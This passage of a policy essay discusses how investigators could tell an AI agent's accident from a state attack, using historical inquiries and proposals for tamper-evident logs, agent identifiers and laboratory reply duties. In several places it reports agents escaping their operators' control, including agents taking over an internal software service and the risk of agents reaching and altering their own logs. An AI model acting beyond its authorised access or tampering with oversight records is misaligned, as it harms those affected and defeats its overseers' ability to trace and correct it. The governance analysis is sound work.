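A central investigator may lack the secret intelligence needed to prove that a state ordered an attack. RAND accepted this and proposed that its consortium say when it couldn't reach a conclusion without government help. This seriously limits efforts to prove guilt, but it matters less after an AI accident, because a match between the victim's records and a private laboratory's logs can clear a rival state without anyone revealing secret intelligence.

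Governments can also block an inquiry. In November 2017 Russia vetoed the renewal of a UN investigation that had named those responsible for chemical attacks in Syria. The following June, the OPCW's members voted 82 to 24 to give its staff that job, and Russia could not veto the decision. Cyber investigators have no comparable treaty organisation. A group of willing states could start one, as the Atlantic Council plan envisaged, though a rival outside the group might reject its findings.

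Eichensehr (2019), in *Decentralized Cyberattack Attribution*, argues for keeping many competing investigators alongside any new body, and speed is one of the main reasons. In June 2016 the security company CrowdStrike blamed Russia for hacking the Democratic National Committee, which runs the US Democratic Party. Other researchers agreed by July, but the US government did not blame Russia publicly until October. If all of them had needed to agree first, the public might not have heard before the November election. Eichensehr adds that private attributions are often more detailed than official ones.

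Eichensehr also argues that different audiences trust different investigators, and that relying on a single body would risk everyone's confidence if that body lost credibility. Competition among investigators can expose weak claims or draw out better evidence. After a security company challenged the FBI's account of the Sony hack, the FBI eventually released more of its reasons for blaming North Korea.

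This is a strong case against giving one body a monopoly, but many investigators can miss the same thing if they all rely on traces from the victim. Security firms analysed the RubyGems packages in May 2026 without identifying OpenAI as the source. An official investigator with a right to question laboratories would have had access to evidence those firms lacked.

### Inquiries into ships, poison and aircraft

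An international inquiry helped Britain and Russia avoid a war over a mistake. In October 1904, Russian warships sailing to fight Japan fired on British fishing boats in the North Sea, apparently taking them for Japanese torpedo boats. Two fishermen died, and Britain prepared its fleet. The two governments agreed to a commission of inquiry, a procedure created in 1899 after the explosion of the Maine. Shany and Schmitt recount that the diplomat who introduced the procedure wanted to gain time and counter inflammatory disinformation.

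Five admirals heard the case in Paris, one each from Britain, Russia, France, the United States and Austria-Hungary. They found in February 1905 that there had been no torpedo boats, and Russia paid compensation. The inquiry was easier than one into an AI accident would be, because nobody disputed whose guns had fired. Russia also had good reason to avoid a second war, since it was already fighting Japan.

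The table shows how long some inquiries took, and what governments did before they had the results.

| Incident | Time to main finding | Response before the finding |
|---|---|---|
| North Sea shooting, 1904 | About four months | Britain prepared its fleet |
| Sinking of the South Korean warship Cheonan, 2010 | 55 days | No known retaliation |
| Flight MH17, 2014 | About 15 months | EU economic sanctions within two weeks |
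| Salisbury poisoning, 2018 | 39 days | More than 100 expulsions |

South Korea waited for the findings of a team that included foreign experts before blaming North Korea for sinking the Cheonan and cutting most trade. Davis and colleagues (2017) praise the team for publishing its technical evidence, but North Korea denied the charge. Britain expelled 23 Russian diplomats ten days after the Salisbury poisoning, and its allies expelled many more before the OPCW, the chemical weapons watchdog, reported. The OPCW confirmed the poison's identity but did not name the attackers. Britain had already identified the poison itself, so Shany and Schmitt conclude that it wanted the OPCW's confirmation for credibility.

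The OPCW's identification team, created as a result of the 2018 vote, names culprits. It needs "reasonable grounds to believe" that someone was responsible, a lower standard than a criminal court's. Its first report, in April 2020, blamed the Syrian air force for three attacks in March 2017. A similar team for AI accidents would have to work faster than that to report before a government responds.

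Air-accident investigations offer a better way to divide the work. Under international civil aviation rules, the country where an aircraft crashes normally leads the inquiry, and the countries where it was registered, operated, designed and built may all take part. The investigators' purpose is to prevent another accident, not to assign blame, and they are supposed to issue a preliminary report within 30 days.

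After a missile destroyed Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people, Dutch safety investigators worked out what had happened to the aircraft, while a separate team from five countries looked for those responsible. Russia vetoed a proposed UN tribunal in 2015, but the team still traced the missile system to a Russian army brigade in 2018. An AI inquiry could be split the same way, letting engineers report that an agent had strayed from its instructions without first establishing who was responsible.

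Flight recorders can also help distinguish an accident from a hostile act. After Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner in 1983, Moscow said the plane had been on a spying mission. Soviet divers recovered the recorders, but the government had a reason to hide evidence that contradicted its accusation, and it kept them secret. Russia handed over the tapes almost ten years later, and international investigators concluded that the crew had strayed off course without noticing.

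### What an AI version would need

An inquiry into an AI accident needs records that already exist when it begins. Gomez and colleagues tested rules for reporting AI incidents and similarly found that a reporting trigger is useless if nobody has the data to tell whether an incident meets it. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends logging each agent's actions, intermediate results and messages to other agents. It also recommends giving every running copy a lasting identifier so that investigators don't confuse agents built on the same model.

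*Who Governs the Machine?* (2026) proposes linking each identifier cryptographically to its agent, naming an accountable human owner, and making the logs tamper-evident. A laboratory could make its logs tamper-evident by calculating a fingerprint of them every hour and depositing it with an outside body. If someone later changed an entry, the logs would no longer match the fingerprint. A foreign ministry would then have less reason to suspect that the laboratory had rewritten its logs after the accident.

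The fingerprint can't show that the original log was complete. Laboratories would still have to record enough and keep the logs where their agents couldn't reach them. The second requirement matters in practice, since OpenAI's agents took over an internal software service in July 2026.

Investigators also need to know whom an agent was working for. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a hypothetical intrusion in which the logs record an agent calling itself "Claude 6.1-Agent". The name doesn't show that Anthropic ordered the break-in, since a customer could have been running the agent, or another AI could have told it that it had permission. A hostile state could also choose the name to mislead investigators. Identifiers help only if someone can check them and trace them to an operator. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* (2025), identifier systems were too new to judge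 whether they would work on a large scale.

Even a laboratory with good logs has to search them to find an accident. *AI Goes Off Script* (Fischer and Presta, 2026) says that companies currently decide how, when and what to report after an AI breakout. Stricter reporting duties would help, but a laboratory can't report an accident it hasn't noticed. If laboratories had a duty to answer the victim's questions, the victim could prompt them to search their logs.

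Under such a duty, an official contact would send laboratories the times, server addresses and account names from an incident and ask whether the activity was theirs. Each laboratory would search its own tests and its customers' activity, and reply within a set time, such as 12 hours. A laboratory that needed more time could say so, but would have to explain what it had checked. The first reply would not need to name a customer. *Who Owns This Agent?* notes that a company that finds the right session and account can stop the agent and preserve evidence. A quick search could therefore also limit the damage.

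Governments should punish laboratories for late or dishonest answers about whether their agents were involved, but not for an honest "yes", because punishing that would give them a reason not to search thoroughly. An honest "no" may still be wrong. Regulators could test for this by arranging for a laboratory's agent to do something harmless, then asking the laboratory whether it recognises the traces.

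The results of those tests would show how far to trust a search that finds no runaway agent. In the payment case, if a search that misses half of all runaway agents finds nothing, the probability that the state was responsible is 85 per cent, which is below the 90 per cent threshold. If the search missed only one agent in ten, finding nothing would raise the probability to 93 per cent, and the government would have grounds to respond. Better searches would therefore protect innocent rivals and make it harder for guilty ones to benefit from doubt.

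The 93 per cent figure holds only if every possible runaway agent belongs to a laboratory that must answer. If half of them ran on private machines or in countries without such a duty, the probability would fall to 84 per cent.

Martin (2026), in *Ancient Babylon, AI, and Cyber Security*, asks the leading AI companies to propose a realistic system of legal accountability for what agents do in cyberspace. This is reasonable because the companies know what can be learned from their logs. But governments should set the deadlines and choose who checks the companies' answers, since a company may want to hide an accident or protect a customer.

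Outside evaluators would need access to the logs, with security clearances and confidentiality terms settled in advance. Otherwise, in the payment case, lawyers could easily spend five days negotiating the terms. The evaluators could compare the laboratory's records with the victim's without giving either side a full copy of the other's.

An American evaluator might persuade an ally, but a Chinese ministry would have little reason to trust one. The commission of 1904 is a better model for that case, because it had one member from each country in the dispute and the rest from elsewhere. A similar commission would need to report only whether an agent had acted without orders. Governments might accept such a body more readily than one that names guilty states. But if a state fooled the commission, it would have an official finding that its attack was an accident.
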